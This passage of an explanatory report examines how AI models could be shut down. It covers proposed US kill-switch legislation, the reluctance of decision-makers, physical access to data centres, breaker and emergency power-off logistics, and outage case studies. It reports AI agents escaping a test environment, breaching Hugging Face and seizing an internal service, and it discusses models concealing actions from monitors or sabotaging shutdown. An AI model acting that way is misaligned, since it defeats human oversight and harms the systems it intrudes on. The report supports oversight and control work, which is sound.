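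- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle their systems as well as shut them down. But the bill's text would only require the department to consider mandating throttling and other graduated measures, such as moving essential services to a backup. The text also leaves "shut down" undefined, so a developer could probably comply using software alone, without involving anyone at the data center.

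The department could give an order only after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
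- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item on deaths and damage requires actual harm. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill doesn't require the goal to be risky. Read literally, it could apply to a coding agent that hides a shortcut from its monitor. The department would then have to choose a measure proportionate to that incident, which would presumably rule out closing the whole service.

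The definition also has a large exception for incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents began their breach of Hugging Face during such a test, so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the department could not order anything. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing."

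Before giving an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, notify users and operators where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, by inspection if necessary. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, after which an unanswered petition would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

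A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the department, while the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted about two days. The department could act sooner if it learned of an incident another way, such as from the victim.

Violators could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for a company that violated the emergency provisions. Even the larger fine may be too small to deter a developer. One that earned $50 billion a year from a model would lose about $137 million a day by switching it off, and the maximum fine is about 15% of that. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order might be more effective than the fine.

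The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for ending one. Aviation regulators have handled this better. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause of two crashes, and lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before its next flight.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ended in early January. Any bill that fails to pass by then has to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

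### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9925, would regulate developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's activities. That power would extend to training and to a company's internal use of a model. The AI Kill Switch Act gives no power over training and might not reach internal use.

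The Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone got hurt. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarizes a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk would also have to involve particular conduct, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control. The Hugging Face breach, which killed nobody, would probably not have qualified on its own.

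A provisional order could last up to 45 days on preliminary evidence. The Secretary could follow it with a final order of up to 90 days, renewable on a new finding of risk. Each order would have to describe how the developer could remove the risk and when the government would withdraw the order. No court could block the provisional order before the final order, although the developer could ask for a hearing inside the department. Penalties would reach $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who knowingly and willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison might influence an executive more than a fine the company would pay.

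Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act wouldn't explicitly require developers to keep a working means of shutdown, or the government to check that they had obeyed. The two bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to suspend a developer over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to section 8.

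The threshold of 10^26 operations could also leave out dangerous models, because it doesn't count the computing a finished model uses for longer reasoning. Ansari finds the same gap in other training thresholds.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. The introduced version would stop states from imposing certain new duties on developers. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws, but no new bill text had followed by late November.

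### Whom the two bills would bind

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that operate a model that would cost more than $100 million in computing to develop at US cloud prices, or a system that includes one. The company must also offer this technology to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would apply to the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who takes part in the suspended activity. These definitions apply to the companies behind a running model roughly as follows.

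| Company | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer that sells its model | Yes | Yes, if its training passed 10^26 operations |
| Cloud provider that sells access to the model | Probably, if it earns enough from it | Probably, as a participant in deployment |
| Cloud provider that only rents servers to the developer | Probably not | Arguable |
| Small firm that adapts a licensed model | No, if it earns less than $500 million from it | Probably, if the order covers the original model |
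| Colocation landlord | No | Doubtful |
| Electric utility | No | Very unlikely |

Amazon, a cloud provider, runs AI models in its Bedrock service in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter. If the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered only a model's developer to shut it down, the copies on Bedrock could keep running until Amazon stopped them. Amazon would probably count as a covered company because it operates the models and sells access to them, but the Secretary might have to send it a separate order.

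Neither bill would put a clear duty on data center operations staff. In the Brown University scenario, a hacking agent runs in a leased hall. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the firm that adapted the model could receive an order only if it had $500 million in revenue from the technology. The original developer would be large enough but has no control over the servers. The landlord controls the electricity but doesn't operate an AI system. The department could therefore find that a covered incident had occurred and still have nobody to send an effective order to.

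The FRONTIER Act might fill part of this gap, since its orders would also apply by default to modified versions of a named model. The firm that adapted the model would then have to stop, and a cloud provider that knowingly kept the agent running might have to as well. A court would have to decide whether a landlord takes part in a deployment by supplying power.

California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers and some operators of large computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez proposes going further, with an emergency power to order cloud providers and other infrastructure operators to interrupt a specific AI activity. Each order would have to include reasons, expire after a short period unless officials showed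 that it was still necessary, and limit the disruption to other users.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not protect people from dismissal or lawsuits if they stop a model in good faith, so a technician's safest course would still be to call someone with authority rather than act alone.

### Willingness to use the switch

People with the authority to stop something valuable often wait. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from the weeks after OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, explains why. A shutdown will definitely hurt people the decision-maker knows, such as colleagues, shareholders and customers. The benefit is that everyone avoids some unknown chance of an unknown disaster. If the shutdown works, no disaster happens to prove it was necessary. Decision-makers can also always find a reason to wait for slightly better evidence,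 so the delays add up until somebody has to decide in a hurry. The essay compares this with NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger despite warnings about the cold, and with the late order to evacuate New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina.

One reader of the essay objected that the board had pressed its button by dismissing Altman. The dismissal stood for a while, the reader argued, and the board lost support only when it became clear that it had no good reason, so people will accept a shutdown if the evidence is strong. The objection has some force, but the evidence about AI systems has seldom been strong at the time. Each early sign that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach had a possible innocent explanation.

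Hesitating to shut down a model can also be reasonable. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government replaced it with a similar one. Drilling permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Someone who shuts down a widely used model on a false alarm could do comparable damage to businesses that had nothing to do with the alarm.

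The essay recommends giving the decision to an independent body, writing clear criteria in advance and rehearsing the procedure. Its example is the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who has no stake in the mission and decides whether to destroy a failed rocket. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms about its agents follows part of this advice by setting the criterion for a pause in advance.

Written criteria for a shutdown don't guarantee that staff will act on them. Airlines train and require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but according to research that Perez cites, pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. Perez also warns that people pay less attention when they monitor a process that rarely requires them to intervene, as on-call engineers and night-shift technicians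 do.

Two accidents on one escalator somewhat support the case for practice. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked emergency button, but riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. A single case can't show that the campaign caused the faster response, and news coverage of the death may have helped as much.

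A technician in a data hall cannot see how a model is behaving, as the riders at Davis station could see a person in trouble, so a threshold based on the model's behavior would be useless there. Facility staff would need a trigger they can check, such as a call from a named engineer whose identity they can confirm, and they would need to have practiced taking that call.

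## Physical access to machines and switches

A technician with a confirmed order to stop a model still has to reach equipment that can stop it. The technician has to enter the site, the data hall, often a locked cage, and the rack, and then find the right breaker, cable or drive. Different people control access to these points, so a technician with most of the keys can still be blocked at one door.

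| Link | Who usually controls it | What a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Guards | Identification and a name on the day's list |
| Data hall | Site operator's security staff | A badge valid for that hall, often with a code or fingerprint |
| Cage | Tenant | The tenant's approval |
| Rack | Owner of the servers | A key and the rack's number |
| Electrical room | Landlord's or site operator's power technicians | A separate badge permission and electrical training |

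Entry is harder to control on a site that is still being expanded. Duke Capital Partners' *Staff Electrical Operator*, a job posting for the AI cloud company Fluidstack, describes a team that keeps live data centers running while construction continues around them. A power outage can also disable the access control system. This happened at a building used by the web host DreamHost, and its staff had trouble getting in.

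Staff need records to find the machines running a model and the switches that power them. The developer's scheduler shows which servers are running the model, an inventory shows which racks hold those servers, and electrical drawings show which breakers feed the racks. A different company may keep each of these records. Drives are the least practical target. Large storage systems usually split each file across many drives and keep spare copies, so pulling out one drive would probably not remove the model's weights.

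### Tenants' cages and landlords' electrical rooms

In a colocation hall, a cage is a wire-mesh enclosure around one tenant's racks. The landlord's staff normally enter it only at the tenant's request or in an emergency such as a fire, and they can't touch the servers without the tenant's permission. The landlord controls the electrical rooms, which tenants normally can't enter. A tenant can therefore unplug individual servers, but only the landlord can open the breaker that feeds the whole cage.

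For "remote hands" work inside the cage, someone on the tenant's approved list files a request. The landlord's technician then follows the instructions, which might be to press a power button, unplug a cable or replace a drive. The technician doesn't normally log in to the server or decide what to disconnect. A developer or cloud provider could use the service to stop a few servers in a building where it has no employees. The service wouldn't help if the tenant refused to stop the model, because nobody would file the request.

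Tenants often know little about the power equipment they depend on. In 2013, engineers at the cloud company DigitalOcean found that many of their New York servers had rebooted. They suspected a power failure but had to phone their landlord, Equinix, to confirm it.

The hosting company RamNode (2017) passed on to its customers a report of an outage that involved more companies. RamNode used a data center run by Cyber Wurx, whose landlord let an outside vendor service a generator without telling Cyber Wurx. A technician from this vendor, which RamNode's customers had probably never heard of, caused a malfunction that cut the utility supply. The generator didn't take over because it was in manual mode.

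Several companies also share the work at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe is one of the site's developers. Oracle has recruited data center technicians, site leads and a physical security manager there, according to Data Center Dynamics. OpenAI advertised for a networking technician to work in Abilene five days a week, inspecting equipment, testing fiber and helping route cables. That technician could probably reach a network cable quickly, but would probably need another company's staff to open a large breaker.

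### How many people are on site

Companies usually announce the total number of permanent jobs at a campus rather than the number of people on each shift. The table's figures for Meta, Amazon and Microsoft come from *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026), those for Shackelford County from an Oracle fact sheet (2025), and those for Abilene from Advisor Perspectives (2025).

| Campus | Permanent jobs announced |
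|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | More than 300 |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | 750 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas (2 gigawatts) | "Hundreds" |
| Oracle and OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | More than 1,600 |
| Stargate (OpenAI and Oracle), Abilene, Texas | At least 57 guaranteed, about 100 expected from the first phase |

These figures are all promises or forecasts, and companies that want local support have a reason to estimate high. The figures also measure different things. The 57 jobs at Abilene were a minimum guaranteed early in the project. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, puts Oracle's usual number at more than a thousand per site, including guards and warehouse staff as well as technicians. Skinner's range for large data centers in general is dozens to a few hundred.

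Far fewer people are present at any one time. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave. If half of Meta's 300 workers in El Paso filled round-the-clock posts, about 30 people would be there at three in the morning, including guards. The number can be much smaller at an ordinary data center. John Booth, a consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that three people are the norm for a night shift. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys the industry, said there was no reliable rule because sites differ so much.

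Operators are also finding it harder to hire. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 38% had a shortage of electrical skills, up 13 percentage points since 2023. Half of advertised technician jobs in the United States had been open for more than a month, according to *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, December 2026). Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle now train technicians through colleges, according to *Tech companies enlist colleges to help them train data center workers* (Valley, 2026).

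Colocation companies have particular trouble keeping staff. In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2025), about half of them said that departing employees had typically stayed less than three years, compared with about three in ten companies that run data centers for their own use. Junior operations staff were the hardest to find and the most likely to leave. The night shift at a colocation site may therefore include people who are still learning which breakers supply power to each data hall.

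### Cutting 100 megawatts by hand

A simple calculation shows how long a manual shutdown might take. It rests on these assumptions:

- The servers draw 100 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling.
- Each rack draws 130 kilowatts, in line with current racks for AI chips.
- Four technicians are already in the halls with permission to act, and each needs one minute per rack, walking included.
- The same load runs through larger breakers of 2.5 MW each, all fully loaded and located between the UPS and the racks.

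100 MW ÷ 130 kilowatts ≈ 770 racks

770 racks ÷ 4 technicians × 1 minute ≈ 3 hours 13 minutes

100 MW ÷ 2.5 MW = 40 breakers

At one minute per breaker, the same four people would finish in ten minutes. Both times are optimistic. If each rack took three minutes, the job would last almost ten hours, about a full shift at most companies in the Uptime Institute's staffing survey.

Duplicate power equipment makes it slower to cut power at the breakers. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% of operators said they most often install two complete sets of power equipment. If both sets feed every rack, opening one breaker moves the load to the other set, so the technicians would have to open 80 breakers.

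AI racks are easier to shut down by hand than ordinary ones because each uses so much power that fewer racks are needed for the same total load. The most common density in the survey was still four to five kilowatts per rack. At five kilowatts, a 100 MW load would be spread over 20,000 racks, and four people would need more than three days to switch them all off.

Abilene is much bigger than the example. According to Connect CRE's *Early Phase of Abilene AI Project Up and Running*, the site is planned to have 1.2 gigawatts in eight buildings. If the computers use about 920 MW of that, they would fill roughly 7,100 racks, and four technicians would need about 30 hours. Oracle has more than four technicians there, but they also have more ground to cover. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) puts the site at more than 1,000 acres. Walking across a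 square of that size would take about 25 minutes.

The position of the breakers matters as much as their number. Opening a breaker on the grid side of the UPS would normally just start the generators. In February 2026, the racks at a Microsoft data center in the western United States lost power only because a transformer broke down and a control fault then kept the generators from taking over the load (Microsoft, *Azure status history*, 2026). The batteries ran out within minutes.

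### Why the quick route does more damage

Each 2.5 MW breaker in the example feeds about 19 racks. If the dangerous model runs on 20 racks and the technicians know which ones, four people could disconnect them in five minutes without touching anything else. If those racks were on 20 different breakers, opening the breakers would also take five minutes, but it would cut off 50 MW, half the total load. Opening the large breakers makes sense when the model fills most of the hall or when nobody can tell which racks it is using.

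Cutting the power would also disrupt other customers. Microsoft's power failure in February disrupted more than twenty of its cloud services, including databases, storage and virtual machines. Staff restored power to every rack in about three and a half hours, but the last services took more than twenty hours to recover. Some customers had gaps in their monitoring data, which could seriously hinder anyone trying to find out what a model had done.

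Practice can shorten recovery. Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* reports that the company took about 72 hours to restart a large data center after a failure in November 2023 and about 10 hours after a later one.

Opening a large breaker takes different training from unplugging a server because a fault can cause an arc flash, an electrical explosion that can kill the person at the panel. Sites usually restrict this work to qualified electrical staff, who wear protective clothing and follow a written sequence that a supervisor has approved. A hardware technician disconnecting one rack mainly needs the rack number and an instruction from its owner. Pressing the emergency power-off (EPO) button is quicker still, but its purpose is to protect people from fire and shock.

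Rushing the electrical sequence would be risky. According to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), failure to follow established procedures is the leading cause of outages that involve human error. A technician who opened the wrong breaker could shut down a hospital's servers and leave the model running.

### Facebook's locked routers

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, now Meta, lost the network that connects its data centers. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the network's capacity took down every connection, and a bug in a checking tool let the command through. Facebook's services were offline for about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

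Facebook (2021) wrote in its own review that the repair was slow partly because engineers couldn't connect from outside, as the normal network and the separate emergency network were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working. The company sent engineers to the data centers, but it had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before anyone could work on the machines.

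People trying to stop a model could face the same delay getting into the building. Once inside, they might have less trouble than Facebook's engineers, because they would only have to disconnect the power, not debug and restart complicated systems. The outage also showed that machines stay on when a data center is disconnected from the network, although power use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts.

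Facebook decided to keep its strict security, which also protects against employees who misuse their access, and to accept slower recovery from rare failures. It promised more testing and better drills. It already ran "storm" exercises, in which it took a service, a data center or a whole region offline, and it credited them with helping engineers restore the load gradually. It had never rehearsed losing the whole network between its data centers, but said it would look for ways to do so.

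### Thirteen chillers in Sydney

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney, part of the company's Australia East cloud region. The voltage dip stopped the chillers that cooled several buildings, and 13 chillers failed to restart on their own. According to Microsoft's account, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, technicians went up to the roofs and restarted the chillers one after another, moving from building to building. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the cooling loop was so hot that a safety mechanism blocked the restart.

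Those five chillers served two data halls, which needed at least four working chillers between them. As the halls heated up, some equipment shut itself down. Almost three hours after the voltage dip, the on-site team began switching off the rest remotely, without going from rack to rack. All the equipment had power again about three and a half hours later, but Microsoft didn't finish restoring every service until September 3.

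The shutdown affected the electricity industry. Australia's energy market operator declared a major incident for its applications in the region, according to Global-Roam's *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023). Global-Roam, which supplies electricity market data, had most of its own services back after almost twelve hours.

Microsoft's preliminary review blamed the size of the night team, calling three people "insufficient" to restart the chillers in time. The company temporarily raised the number to seven. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that the team had followed the emergency procedure without success. Microsoft later said that only three technicians on site could reset chillers, but that other staff had also been there. It also concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving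 the busiest halls.

The company rewrote its emergency procedure to restart chillers in that order and changed the control software so that they would restart automatically. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data center operations in the Asia-Pacific region, argued that people should never have to fix a problem that software can fix. Automation is a sensible way to keep servers running, but it gives operators less reason to keep enough people on site at night to disconnect hundreds of racks by hand.

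## Emergency power-off

An emergency power-off (EPO) is the closest thing a data center has to a single off switch. Pressing one button sends a signal to open every breaker connected to it. In the 100-megawatt example, four technicians needed about ten minutes to open forty breakers by hand, while an EPO could open them all in about a second. Engineers designed the EPO for firefighters, who need to know that a room has no live equipment before they spray water into it. US rules don't require one at many sites.

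### What the button does

The engineer Mike Holt describes the usual design in EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012), an article in an electrical trade magazine. A typical EPO for one room works like this:

1. Someone presses a button beside a main exit, often after lifting a cover or breaking a light lock.
2. The button completes a small control circuit, which operates a relay.
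3. The relay opens a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) or energizes a coil in each breaker that makes it trip.
4. The servers lose power.
5. The same button, or one beside it, turns off the room's cooling and closes the dampers, flaps in the air ducts that hold back smoke and fire.

The lights can stay on, because the rules cover only the electronics and the cooling.

An emergency power-off (EPO) button won't shut down the servers if its breakers are on the grid side of the UPS, because the servers will keep running on batteries. Lamendola gives a similar warning in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* about firefighters who shut off only the main supply. Firefighters may do this at a site without an EPO, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No*. They could then walk into a live room believing it was safe.

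An EPO therefore has to cut the UPS output. If the UPS is inside the computer room, the US electrical code has long required the same control to cut the circuits into and out of the UPS and to disconnect its battery from the servers. Solar365 reproduces the 2008 version of this rule. If the UPS is in another room, the breakers after it can open while its batteries stay fully charged. The generators can also keep running, because their power enters the chain before the UPS and the open breakers block it.

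Batteries inside the racks sit beyond the breakers, so they could keep the chips running briefly after an emergency power-off (EPO) unless the designers also connected them to the EPO system.

The button can fail too. In the common design, pressing it completes a circuit, so the button does nothing if a wire is broken or the control supply is dead. Engineers can reverse the logic so that a broken wire trips the breakers, but then a trivial fault could shut down the whole hall.

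### When a US site needs an EPO

The EPO rule comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt into law. NFPA, the fire-safety association that publishes the code, revises it every three years. Article 645 lets builders run cables under a raised floor by looser methods than the code normally allows, such as leaving flexible conduit unfastened. In return, they must provide a way to disconnect all the electronics and dedicated cooling in the room, or in a marked zone of it.

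Builders can avoid the button by wiring the room under the ordinary rules instead of Article 645, or by qualifying the equipment as a "critical operations data system". The code, as quoted in EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018), defines this as a system that needs to run continuously for "public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity". Almost any commercial data center could claim business continuity, although the local authority has to agree.

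| How the owner builds the room | Remote EPO control under Article 645 | What the owner has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Looser wiring | Required | Disconnects for electronics and cooling, fire-resistant walls, restricted entry |
| Looser wiring, critical operations | Not required | An approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff always available to advise firefighters, smoke detection, fire suppression, suitable cables |
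| Ordinary wiring | Not required | Wiring that meets the code's general rules |

A site in the last row may have no EPO, and Article 645 does not require it to have a written procedure for cutting the power or anyone on hand who knows how.

This route is still available under the 2026 edition. *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, by a building official who writes as jar546, explains that the draft moved the relevant conditions to another section and left them almost unchanged. The official admits enforcing the EPO rule for years on projects that may not have needed it. Designers argued, but none pointed out that their ordinary wiring exempted them.

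Under the 2013 edition of NFPA 75, a separate standard on fire protection for computer equipment, power to the electronics should disconnect without anyone pressing a button when a gas system floods the room to put out a fire. Owners could keep the power on if a documented risk analysis showed that they needed to, as a hospital might for its data center. Not every local government adopts the standard, but designers often follow it anyway.

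NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalog that US federal agencies use, includes a control called PE-10 for systems of moderate or high importance. According to the wording reproduced by Open Security Architecture, an organization must be able to shut off power in an emergency, put the switches where authorized staff can reach them, and protect them from unauthorized use. The last two requirements conflict somewhat, because locking the switches against saboteurs also slows down firefighters.

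FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires labeled shutoff switches near more than one exit, each under a cover that prevents accidental use, according to Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*. A cover does little to stop an employee who means to press the button. PE-10 also lets the organization choose which systems or components the switch controls, so a provider could comply without being able to shut down a whole building from one place.

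### Why owners don't want one

An EPO defeats all the spare power equipment that owners pay for. IT managers "dread" the buttons and see them as single points of failure, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*. Holt found that owners who rejected Article 645 nearly always did so to avoid a shutoff.

Holt thought most owners who objected to the button were mistaken. Covers, locks and clear signs make an accidental press much less likely, and the button lets rescuers enter more safely. A room that needs fire hoses is about to stop working anyway. This is a good argument about fires, but it doesn't address owners' worry about having the button on the wall during the many years without a fire.

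Operators seldom publish the cause and cost of an accidental press, so it is hard to say how often that worry comes true. False alarms in fire suppression systems are better documented. DCD's *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes* describes a review of reported data center fires in which only 65% were real. The others were misreports or cases where something other than a fire had triggered the suppression system, whose discharge can itself damage hard drives. Downtime averaged 17.5 hours. At a site that follows NFPA 75 without the exemption, a false gas release would cut the power, just as pressing the button would.

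The companies that run the largest AI sites do not appear to have published which of their halls have an EPO or how much each button switches off. Many could probably avoid having one, because newer halls often put heavy AI racks on a solid floor and so gain little from the looser rules for wiring under a raised floor that come with an EPO. PE-10 gives cloud companies that want federal customers a reason to install one.

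Even a site with an EPO button in every hall might have no button for the whole campus. At Abilene, with its eight planned buildings, staff would have to press at least eight buttons unless the builders had linked them. Linking them would do little for fire safety, because a fire in one building is no reason to cut power to the other seven.

### A cluster after a full EPO

If someone did press the button in a hall full of AI chips, events would probably follow this order:

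| Time after the press | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under a second | Breakers open. The chips stop, and everything in their memory disappears |
| Seconds to minutes | Requests in progress fail. Software elsewhere sends new ones to other sites |
| Minutes to hours | Staff find out why someone pressed the button, inspect the equipment and get permission to restore power |
| Hours | Staff restart power and cooling in stages, then the network, storage and servers |
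| Hours to days | Servers reload the weights, training resumes from its last save, and engineers repair whatever did not come back |

The later rows are estimates based on outages at ordinary data centers, such as Microsoft's in February 2026, when services took much longer to return than power did. Operators have published little about how long a large AI cluster takes to restart after a sudden loss of power.

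A training run loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to continue. Suppose a run on 20,000 chips saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A power cut at a random moment would destroy 15 minutes of work on average:

20,000 chips × 0.25 hours = 5,000 chip-hours

At $3 per chip-hour, the lost work costs $15,000, while leaving the same chips idle for a day would cost $1.44 million. A developer who hesitates to press the button will therefore mostly be worrying about how long the restart takes.

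An emergency power-off leaves the model's weights on the drives. Many servers are set to start automatically when power returns, and the scheduler may then restart the jobs it had been running. A technician who resets the breakers without knowing why someone opened them could restart the dangerous model.

An orderly shutdown avoids most of the damage. Before anyone cuts the power, engineers stop sending new requests to the hall, let the current ones finish, save a checkpoint, copy the logs to another site and shut down the servers' operating systems. This takes minutes at best, and longer if the storage is busy. It also leaves the developer with a clean copy of the training run.

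An orderly shutdown also requires the servers to execute commands. If a model had taken control of the software that manages them, as OpenAI's agents did with one internal service, engineers could not be sure that a command to stop had worked. The EPO doesn't use that software, so it is a reasonable last resort when the servers in a hall no longer respond to operators, although any logs still in memory would be lost.

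### Strasbourg: ninety minutes to make a site safe

On March 10, 2021, a fire destroyed one of the buildings at the Strasbourg data center of OVH, a French cloud company. About 3.6 million websites went offline. *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, France's office for investigating industrial accidents, records in detail how people tried to cut all power to the data center.

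| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Alarm from a power room in building SBG2 |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive, see electrical arcs and hold back their water |
| 01:13 | OVH staff cut backup power in SBG2 |
| 01:28 | OVH staff cut backup power in the other three working buildings |
| 01:50 | The grid company cuts the supply remotely |
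| 02:14 | SBG2, now completely on fire, still has current |
| About 02:30 | Investigators' estimate of when the site was electrically safe |
| 03:28 | Firefighters' record shows no current anywhere on the site |

The grid company cut the supply 52 minutes after it was ordered to, and the site took about an hour and a half to become safe. The site had no main cutoff that was easy to reach during a fire. When asked whether its crew could switch off the substation that fed SBG2, the grid company answered that the substation belonged to OVH. When the crew arrived at 01:27, the fire was too close to work there. The grid company finally opened the lines at its own substation further up the network.

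Before the grid company cut the supply, OVH's staff had to disable the generators, which would otherwise have started automatically despite the fire. The batteries were then the only remaining source of power, and nobody on site knew how long they would last. Investigators later estimated that they ran for about twenty minutes after the other sources were gone.

BEA-RI concluded that a data center should be able to isolate itself from the grid without waiting for an outside company. It also found that the backup power sources that normally protect customers can obstruct the emergency services unless there are prepared procedures and simple ways to disable them.

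A team trying to stop a model in a building that was not on fire could work faster than the one in Strasbourg, because it could walk up to the substation. But everyone in Strasbourg agreed that the power had to go off, and two technicians and a guard were there from the first minute. A dispute over whether a model was dangerous could easily take up the same ninety minutes before anyone tried to cut the power.

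OVH (2022) replied to the investigators that it had set up emergency procedures for cutting the power quickly and rewritten its electrical documents so that firefighters could follow them. It was also installing remote cutoffs for separate zones so that customers in unaffected parts of a site would keep power. Zoned cutoffs would also suit an AI incident if someone could identify which zone the model was running in.

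### Daejeon: a fire that began with a disconnection

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs a government data center in Daejeon. On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded there as technicians disconnected a UPS battery module to move it, according to ESS News' *South Korea hit by 'digital Pearl Harbor'*. Asia Business Daily reported that the fire started while workers were cutting the power to replace a battery.

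An EPO can disconnect the batteries from the servers in a moment, but the energy stays in the cells, and a damaged lithium cell can heat itself until it burns. In the Daejeon fire, the gas suppression system discharged but had little effect because such cells produce their own oxygen, as Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* explains. Firefighters limited their use of water for fear of destroying government data. They needed about ten hours to control the fire and almost 22 to put it out.

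Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* that the fire directly damaged 96 of the building's 647 government systems. Hundreds more went offline in a deliberate shutdown to prevent further harm, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025).

The restart followed the order any large computer room needs. Workers had removed all 384 ruined UPS batteries by the afternoon of September 27. Precision cooling came back at 5:30 the next morning, and by 7:00 more than half of the network equipment and nearly all of the core security devices were running (Asia Business Daily, *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*). The services took far longer. Almost four weeks after the fire, about 450 of 709 affected services were working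 again, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), which used a later and larger count of affected services. By then, the police had booked five people for professional negligence.

The long recovery is a poor guide to how long an undamaged AI cluster would take to restart, since fire and smoke had ruined equipment that the surviving systems relied on. The case is more useful as a warning about rushed electrical work. The people at the batteries were doing planned maintenance, and a crew that hurriedly disconnected UPS batteries to keep a model off would take a similar risk with less preparation. Opening the breakers at the UPS output would stop the servers without anyone touching the batteries.

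### The Gulf: firefighters cut the power

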